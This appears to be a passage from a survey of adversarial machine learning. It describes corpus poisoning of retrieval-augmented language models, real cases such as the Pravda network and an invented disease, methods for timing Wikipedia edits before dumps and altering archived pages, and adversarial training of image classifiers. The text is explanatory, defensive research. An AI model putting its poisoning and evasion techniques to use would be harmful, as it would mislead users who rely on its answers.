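Planted documents can also make a system less useful without producing a particular answer. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only which documents the retriever returned. They used 623 questions and two small collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

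Five documents written for one question made up 0.10 per cent of SciFact and 0.14 per cent of NFCorpus. They lowered nDCG@10 by 40 to 62 per cent across the two collections and three older retrievers. One of the retrievers was BM25, which compares words instead of learned vectors. BGE-small, which uses a neural encoder, had its nDCG@10 fall from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact.

The documents could do this without a false claim or an instruction. Repeating the question accounted for nearly all the damage to BM25, and adding an instruction to the documents changed BGE-small's score on SciFact only from 0.269 to 0.271. On NFCorpus, adding the instruction made the attack on BGE-small less harmful.

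Relevant documents often stayed in the list but moved down. With a retriever that combined two methods, at least one relevant document was in the top ten for 66.3 per cent of SciFact questions before the attack and 54.7 per cent after it. The effect of this drop in rank depends on how many passages the model reads, since a model that reads ten may still see the relevant one when a model that reads five may see only planted text. Sung and colleagues did not generate answers, so their figures are not attack success rates.

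### If the attacker does not know the question

The high success rates above come from attackers who knew the exact question in advance. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question after they had planted the passages, success fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS MARCO. An attacker therefore does not need the exact wording, but the attacker in this test still knew what the user would ask.

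Sung and colleagues gave the attacker only some of the question's words. On 162 SciFact questions with at least eight useful words, an attacker given two randomly chosen words got a planted document into the top ten 39.5 per cent of the time, and one given four words did so 89.5 per cent of the time. These figures would probably be lower in a collection of millions, which would contain many more genuine documents with the same words.

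Other attacks target a group of questions. Wang and colleagues optimised one document to stop the system from answering 25 questions that all contained a word such as "xbox". It blocked answers to 88 to 96 per cent of the questions, depending on the word, compared with 76 to 88 per cent for the unoptimised text. Blocking answers to a group of questions is easier than planting false ones, since the same text can work for every question, whereas a believable false answer usually has to fit a particular question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes attacks in the style of search-engine optimisation, which try to make a document visible for many questions about one concept.

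### If honest passages compete

Fetching more passages makes genuine evidence more likely to determine the answer. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages, k, from 5 to 50 but still planted only five, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99 to 41 per cent. That rate is still high given that only a tenth of the passages were planted, possibly because many of the other 45 did not mention the answer and so did not contradict the false claim.

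A larger collection also contains more passages that can outrank a planted one. In Qian's tests, when the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 86.4 to 74.2 per cent, and the success rate fell from 59.8 to 41.5 per cent. Success fell more than retrieval did, probably because the model was also reading better genuine passages alongside the planted one. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found the same decline for every kind of attack it tested as the collections grew. It also measured lower success rates for PoisonedRAG than Zou and colleagues had, which it attributes to different language-model settings.

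Attackers may also compete with one another. If two companies each plant passages that recommend their own product, they cannot both fill the same five places. *Needle-in-RAG* notes that, for this reason, success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading.

What the model learned in training can also keep a planted document from setting the answer. Qian found that SilentRetrieval tended to fail on questions about well-established constants, such as the speed of light, which made up about 18 per cent of its failures. Questions about obscure or recent matters are probably easier targets, because the model learned less about them in training and the collection may hold few genuine passages on them.

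### Full search systems and current models

Many working systems do more than fetch the passages with the most similar vectors. They may combine vectors with word matching, then re-sort the candidates with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together. They also split long documents into chunks, which may separate the part of a planted document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false claim.

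*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that chunking and reranking severely weakened existing attacks, but an attack designed for both did better. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also treats reranking as only a partial defence. In Qian's tests, a reranker lowered SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5 to 46.8 per cent, and adding word matching lowered it to 41.5 per cent. When the attacker optimised against the same reranker, the rates rose to 51.2 per cent with the reranker alone and 44.1 per cent with word matching added, but this took about three times as much computation per document.

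An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses has to rely on transfer, meaning that documents made for one retriever also work on another. Documents that Qian optimised for a public retriever reached its top ten 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for an OpenAI embedding model and 57.2 per cent for one from Cohere. Divide and Doubt, which in its basic form uses no information about the retriever, did equally well with two retrievers but much worse with a third, DPR, which fetched only 43 per cent of the planted passages. The average success rate across eight set-ups fell from 59 to 41 per cent with DPR.

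All these tests used collections that the researchers controlled. A web search engine also weighs signals such as links from other sites, and a new page may never rank highly enough for a model to read it. The success rates therefore apply once a document is in the collection and are weak evidence of how often an attacker could reach the top results of a commercial search engine.

The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest commercial model among the targets was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Divide and Doubt used only open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. More capable models might detect that a passage contradicts what they learned in training, or search again before answering. In the earliest tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-4 on 97 per cent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, as often as against the 7-billion-weight version of Llama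 2, so greater ability alone did not help. Both models were instructed to answer from the passages they received, and almost all of those passages supported the false answer.

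## What changes when the documents are public and archived

The experiments on planted passages assumed the attacker could already add text to a collection. How hard that is depends on the collection. A retrieval system may search a copy of Wikipedia, papers from a preprint server, a crawl of the web, or pages saved by a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Strangers write nearly all of this text, and anyone can read it. Many systems also search a snapshot, a dated copy that does not include later edits.

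In the classic evasion attack, the attacker submits an altered input and changes one output. The defender receives every attempt and can log it, slow it down or block the sender. Public, archived documents change this in several ways, some of which help the defender.

### The attacker is an author

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, reported that he had published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. It ranked him first in a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took 20 minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that resisted it.

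This kind of attacker never has to submit anything to the system, because the victim asks the question. Query limits and account bans, which hinder black-box attacks on classifiers, therefore don't hinder this one. The attacker also has no perturbation budget, since the page need not resemble an honest original. The attack only requires that the system retrieve the planted page and that the model answer from it.

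But the author of a page does not control the question. Germain avoided this problem by choosing a subject that nobody else had covered. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is flat, which made the topic easy to dominate. It also means hardly anyone would have asked the question by chance. Germain says companies use the same method on subjects people do ask about, including health products and personal finance.

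Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put her in first place, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but his explanation is plausible. A correction uses many of the same words as the claim it corrects, so a retriever may fetch both, and a model that fails to distinguish them may count them as two sources for the claim.

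### Retrieval can be rehearsed

Someone attacking a commercial classifier must query it or use a surrogate and hope it is similar enough. When a system retrieves from a public collection, the attacker can download that part of the target. They can index the same copy of Wikipedia with a public retriever, run the target question, and see what score a new passage must beat. They can then revise the passage until it beats that score, without querying the real system.

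The attacker can also run thousands of likely questions to find the ones with the weakest genuine passages. UniC-RAG, a method from Tran and colleagues, optimises a small set of texts to target many questions at once. Its success depends on how closely the attacker's sample of questions matches what people ask.

Rehearsal is less reliable if the real system uses a different retriever, and nobody outside Google can download Google's index. An attacker can still test a published page by asking the chatbot about it, as Germain did. Operators can also run the same search to find the questions that depend on one or two passages, and add better sources before anyone exploits them.

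### The Pravda network

The largest known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and suspected that the articles were meant for AI models. The network had few human readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

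NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a prompt written to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 per cent of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48.22 per cent and gave no useful answer in the rest.

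The 33 per cent figure does not measure the network's influence. Only 56 responses, or 12 per cent, linked to Pravda articles that spread false claims, and chatbots sometimes cited such articles while refuting them. The network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeated one could have found it at the original source.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, using four instances of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating claims that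 chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. The two audits also tested different chatbots and mostly different questions, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent has several possible causes.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts about biological laboratories that closely matched Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Three prompts is a small sample, but the result is consistent with Germain's experience and with the experiments in which honest passages competed with planted ones.

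This explanation is compatible with manipulation. An attacker who can read the collection would look for such gaps, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them without looking. Alyukov and colleagues note that someone may create a void deliberately. But their results count against the stronger claim that the network has changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects.

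Later figures do not establish the network's effect. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24 per cent on Pravda claims, counting both repeated claims and non-responses. The same measure in March would have been about 52 per cent, but the two audits may have used different claims. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without the network's pages in the collection, but outsiders cannot remove pages from a live search engine.

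False claims can also spread from one collection to another. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia cited Pravda sites and that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini included Pravda content. A system that searches only a copy of Wikipedia might therefore repeat the network's claims.

### One document, many readers

Because a planted document can reach many users, it matters how long it lasts, and copies may survive after its publisher deletes it.

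In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which they linked to blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, a format in which other researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The team left obvious clues that the disease was fake, such as thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up," according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

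By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of the questions named the disease, while others described only coloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she listed symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the common explanations. Her experiment was a demonstration and did not measure how often chatbots make this mistake.

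She had wanted to show how text from web crawls enters a model's training data. But the disease appeared in answers within a few months, so some chatbots may have found the posts through web search instead. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two routes, and deleting the posts would correct only the answers that came from search.

The preprints also misled people. Osmanovic Thunström says an article in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which made the disease look better established. In November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published a study of dark skin around the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The editor-in-chief retracted it on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three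 irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and records that the paper's authors disagree with the decision. The notice does not name the disease, but the subject and timing fit Osmanovic Thunström's account.

A retraction helps a retrieval system only if the system connects the notice to the paper. Here the notice and the paper are separate records with separate identifiers, so a retriever may rank one highly and miss the other. A question about bixonimania would match a paper that used the word but might not match a notice that never mentions it. A snapshot made between November 2024 and March 2026 would contain the paper but no notice. The preprint server has taken down the two preprints, but this does not delete them from earlier copies. A single case cannot show how often systems answer from retracted papers.

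### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker can still get false text into a copy of the site by making the edit shortly before the copy is made. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied datasets used to train models, not retrieval systems, but their argument about timing also applies to retrieval because it concerns what enters a copy, not how the copy is later used.

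Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers, taking nearly a day. Because the pace hardly varied, an attacker could predict when the copying would reach a given article:

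predicted time ≈ start of this dump + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last dump).

Suppose the last dump began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40. If the next dump begins at 2:00, it should reach the article at about 11:40. An attacker who inserts a false date at 11:00 needs it to last about 40 minutes. If an editor restores the correct date at 12:30, the dump will still contain the false one.

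The predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. Carlini and colleagues combined them with 18 months of editing records, in which about 32 per cent of reversals took more than an hour. Using cautious assumptions about timing, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. They did not test this with real edits because they considered that unethical. In practice, editing limits and account blocks would keep anyone from altering so many articles.

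Someone who wants to change one answer needs to edit only one article, and can try again if the first attempt fails. If each attempt independently had a 6.5 per cent chance of success, 24 attempts in a year would give 1 − 0.935²⁴ ≈ 80 per cent. Editors would probably notice the repeated vandalism and protect the page, so the real chance is lower. Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

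A retrieval system keeps the false date for as long as its operator uses that dump, which could be years. The next dump will contain the corrected article unless the attacker succeeds again, so a system that updates twice a month would lose the error within weeks.

Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to make malicious edits harder to time. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text in place all day. Vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, so this would protect about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24), as long as the attacker did not keep restoring the edit from new accounts. Wikipedia could also hold each dump for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per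 cent. Neither measure would help much with articles that nobody watches.

### What a fixed copy gives the defender

Once an operator has a snapshot, the attacker can no longer change it, which limits adaptive attacks. An attacker who planted a document in 2025 cannot revise the operator's copy to evade a filter installed in 2026, although they may have anticipated such a filter. The operator keeps this advantage until they update the collection, which they must do if the system is to answer questions about recent events.

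With a fixed copy, an auditor can also test what caused a wrong answer by asking the question again, removing one retrieved passage at a time, and seeing when the answer changes. Neither side could run this experiment in the dispute over the Pravda network. If the copy is public, readers can look up the passage too, though Germain says people seldom follow the links in AI answers.

Operators and auditors can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same copy. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Hashes matter most for collections that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with captions, and each user downloads the images from their original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have expired, so anyone can buy them and supply different images. Carlini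 and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the collection, or about 40,000 images. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. A retrieval system that keeps a list of trusted pages and downloads them afresh has the same weakness.

If the publisher of the list supplies hashes, users can reject anything that has changed. Six of the collections in the study adopted them. But hashes also reject harmless changes, such as resized images. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes also can't detect false information that was present when they were computed, so if the Wikipedia dump already contained the false date, it would still match its hash.

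### Archived pages that change

Readers may use a web archive to check what a page used to say, but what they see can change. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History*, demonstrated this in 2017 with a copy of the Reuters home page that the Wayback Machine had saved in 2011. The page loaded some of its content from another domain, which had since expired. The researchers bought that domain and replaced headlines and pictures for everyone who viewed the archived page, without breaking into the archive or changing its stored data. The Wayback Machine responded by configuring its pages so that browsers would not load such outside content, and by showing users the dates of a page's separate parts.

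The problem persisted after these fixes. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) used their own websites to test eight archives, including the Wayback Machine. Seven let a site's owner change how a page looked after the archive had saved it. In one method, the page contains a program that requests a second file dated 2050. Several archives respond to such a date with the nearest version they have. The owner can therefore have the archive save a new version of that file years later, and the old page will load it. The eighth archive, Archive.Today, did not allow such changes and removes all programs from the pages it saves.

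The effect on a retrieval system depends on how it reads the archive. These changes would not affect a system that takes text directly from the stored file and runs no programs, but a person checking its answer in a browser would see them. An attacker could therefore plant a false claim, wait for the system to copy it, and then make the archived page look harmless to anyone who followed the citation, which would hinder an audit and leave the false answer in place.

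A site could also deceive all eight archives during capture. It can recognize their crawlers by their network addresses and other technical traces, then give the archive one text and human visitors another. The stored file itself is then false, and hashing it does not reveal the deception.

Outsiders also cannot rely on hashing the pages that an archive displays. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues loaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. They computed each hash from the whole page, including its images and other embedded files. Although the pages were supposed to be fixed, 88.45 per cent produced more than one hash. The causes included programs that ran differently each time and banners added by the archives. A hash of the original stored file would avoid these problems, but archives generally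 do not publish those files. An operator who wants a verifiable collection should therefore store the text that the retriever searches and publish it with its hash.

The table sets out whom each change favours, compared with an attacker who submits an input and affects one output.

| Change | Favours | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes a document and someone else asks the question | Attacker | The attacker can predict the question, and few honest documents answer it |
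| Anyone can read the collection | Attacker | The attacker's retriever ranks passages much as the real one does |
| Anyone can read the collection | Defender | The operator finds poorly covered questions first and adds reliable sources |
| One document reaches many users | Attacker | Nobody removes it from the copy that the system searches |
| Copies follow a predictable schedule | Attacker | The false edit survives until the copying reaches it |
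| Later edits cannot enter the snapshot | Defender | The false text was not there at the time of capture, and a hash covers the stored text |
| Later corrections cannot enter either | Attacker | The operator neither updates the copy nor checks a separate list of retractions |
| Auditors and readers can trace an answer to a dated document | Defender | They see the same stored text that the system read, and they take the trouble to check |

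## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and training it on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues did it with PGD in 2017. Most of the evidence concerns images.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst change the budget allows:

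minimise over θ the average over examples (x, y) of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum is the untargeted attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so each training step uses a short PGD attack instead:

```
inputs: labelled images, budget ε, step size α, K steps

repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of images x with correct labels y
    δ ← random noise in [−ε, +ε] for each pixel
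    repeat K times:                    # weights fixed
        g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) for the pixels
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to [−ε, +ε]
        clip x + δ to [0, 1]
    h ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) for the weights
    move the weights a small step against h
```

In a linear classifier, the worst L∞ change of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score drops by 0.96, as in the earlier example. With only 100 weights of size 0.05, it would drop by 0.16. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong signals over many faint ones.

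### Models that only appear robust

Training with one FGSM step instead of ten PGD steps takes much less computation, but it can fail to make the network robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports tests of this method on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 4/255, the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.6 per cent. With a budget of 8/255, it was zero, although the network still labelled 84.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

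A network trained on FGSM examples can reduce its training loss without becoming robust, because FGSM tests only one point for each image. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel pattern grows from 0 to 4/255 and falls again by 8/255. FGSM goes directly to 8/255 and finds a harmless image, while PGD, with steps of 2/255, passes through the harmful one. Starting FGSM from a random point raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 35.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to zero again at a larger perturbation budget.

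PGD training has a slower failure, called robust overfitting. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then falls significantly as training continues. A common remedy is to attack a set of held-out images after each pass through the data and keep the weights that were most accurate on them.

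### Separating accuracy from stability with TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. They divided a classifier's errors under attack into images it already mislabels and images it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. If a classifier has 90 per cent ordinary accuracy and 60 per cent robust accuracy, 10 per cent of all images are of the first kind and 30 per cent are of the second.

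TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of label probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists match and grows as they become more different. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attack changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 5 the second term adds 1.13. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises a change in the network's answer even if the original answer was wrong.

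A larger β usually trades ordinary accuracy for stability, but the best value depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered its ordinary accuracy from 94.4 to 93.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 71.3 to 70.7 per cent. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had long held the records.

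### The record on CIFAR-10

The standard test uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack to 73.71 per cent. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then modified that network after training and reached 75.28 per cent.

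| Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet with extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| WideResNet with 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Modified WideResNet, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

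RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries in July 2026, when the MeanSparse network still led on CIFAR-10 and the newest entry dated from 2024. RobustBench's organisers also invite results from attacks tailored to a particular model.

The last gain, from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent, needs that kind of test because MeanSparse replaces any internal value close to its average with the average, which blocks small changes but also removes the gradient there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but they tried an adaptive attack only on a much smaller network. Robust accuracy there was 53.6 per cent with a mild version of the filter and 51.6 per cent without it. An attack that uses no gradients also did worse against the filtered network. These results suggest that the gain is real, but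 they don't establish its size on the record-holding model.

### What data and compute added

Robust networks resist attacks much better on images they have trained on than on new ones. Amini and colleagues found that, under a PGD-type attack, one of the 2023 WideResNets labelled 93.4 per cent of its training images correctly but only 73.9 per cent of test images. The gap was six points on unaltered images. Training on more varied images is an obvious way to narrow the gap under attack.

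CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers make more with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a vision transformer by attacking it with 40-step PGD. Training on the real photographs alone gave 56.9 per cent robust accuracy and 77.2 per cent ordinary accuracy. When 90 per cent of the training images came from a set of 50 million synthetic ones, these rose to 73.8 and 94.4 per cent. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so a WideResNet would probably gain less.

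Increasing model size and training time added less. Under AutoAttack, the original model scored 71.3 per cent and a larger transformer scored 72.2 per cent. Training the original three times as long raised its score to 72.5 per cent, and training the larger one five times as long raised its score to 75.0 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict such gains by training WideResNets of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality. For data of a given quality, they fitted the loss under attack to

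A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. With good synthetic data, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at roughly the same rate. The 2023 record-holder had been too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.6 per cent instead of 70.7.

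Their fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record-setting model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten, and a better architecture or training method could follow a different curve.

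### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. Reznik and colleagues report that Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million weights, correctly labels 79.7 per cent of 1,000 images when they are unaltered and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. On the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, it scores 78.9 and 59.6 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's analysis was Swin-L with MeanSparse added, at 62.1 per cent.

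*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher result that was missing from the leaderboard. Its transformer, with a billion weights, scored 83.9 per cent on unaltered images and 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack. The training method, AdvXL, first trains on small images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. Most of the training images came from the web with captions instead of labels, so the network learned to match each altered image with its caption.

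Wang and colleagues also changed one factor at a time, measuring robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. A larger network raised it from 52.5 to 54.7 per cent. Drawing the same number of training samples from a dataset ten times as large raised it to 56.1 per cent, and training for nearly three times as many samples raised it to 58.3 per cent. A still larger network trained on more than a billion web images reached 68.2 per cent. They saw no sign of a plateau, but they tested a much narrower range than the one over which Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated.

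### Images that people also misread

The predicted limit of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 led Bartoldson and colleagues to suspect that the test was flawed. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed anything clear, and others clearly showed an object of a different class.

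If people could correctly label all the images the network got right, their average accuracy on the full altered set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted limit. This is a rough estimate from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some unaltered ones too. But each person did at least 21 per cent worse on the altered images than on the originals.

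A perturbation limit of 8/255 does not guarantee that the original label is still correct. PGD can succeed against an ordinary network with changes that look like noise, but against a robust one it often has to change what the image appears to show. The benchmark then counts the network's answer as an error even though people would give the same label. A fairer test would limit the size of the change and also check that the altered images still match their original labels.

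Invalid images explain only part of the network's errors, however. Removing them raises its robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, but it also raises the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

### Training time and lost accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. AdvXL's largest model used about 12 times as much compute as the previous ImageNet record-holder, and would have needed about 250 times as much without its shortcuts.

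The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is easy to miss because papers usually compare robust models only with each other. Bunzel compared 184 of RobustBench's 186 models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test | Average accuracy lost | Most robust model: unaltered, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 93.6%, 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 95.5%, 87.3% |
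| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 75.1%, 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8%, 62.1% |

About half of these comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the same one. Among the comparisons that matched exactly, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model is 99.5 per cent accurate on ordinary images. The most robust model is 93.6 per cent accurate on ordinary images and 75.3 per cent accurate on attacked ones. If the undefended model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes are equally serious, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images.

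### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is inherent. They used artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of many weak features, say 900, equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

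A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in an average of 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so the average has the correct sign 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label by that amount, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time. The same budget cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack.

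The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label, so a classifier that relies on them must fail, however it combines them. On this data, any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent.

The proof is sound, but it applies to data constructed so that robustness and accuracy conflict. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the two could be reconciled under a better definition of robustness. People are accurate on ordinary images and on most altered ones, so recognising photographs does not require a trade-off as large as today's.

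In experiments, the loss of ordinary accuracy varied with the method. *RobustART* (2021) found that half adversarial training raised the ordinary accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the RobustBench entry with the highest ordinary accuracy combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the network and dataset grew. These methods have so far reduced the loss but not removed it.

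### Changes outside the budget

A network trained for one perturbation budget can fail against an attacker with a somewhat larger one. Amini and colleagues tested a small network trained at 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell from 49.1 per cent at that budget to 28.1 per cent at 12/255 and 12.0 per cent at 16/255.

Protection against attacks measured by other distances varies. AdvXL's largest model trained only on L∞ attacks, but it scored 70.4 per cent under an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7 per cent under an L1 budget of 75. An earlier network, RobArch-L, scored 48.9 per cent on the L∞ test but only 14.7 per cent on the L1 test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on an automated testing tool, recommends testing several distances because testing only one can miss a model's worst failures. None of these tests covers a bright sticker or a rotated object, which can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

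### How many examples robustness needs

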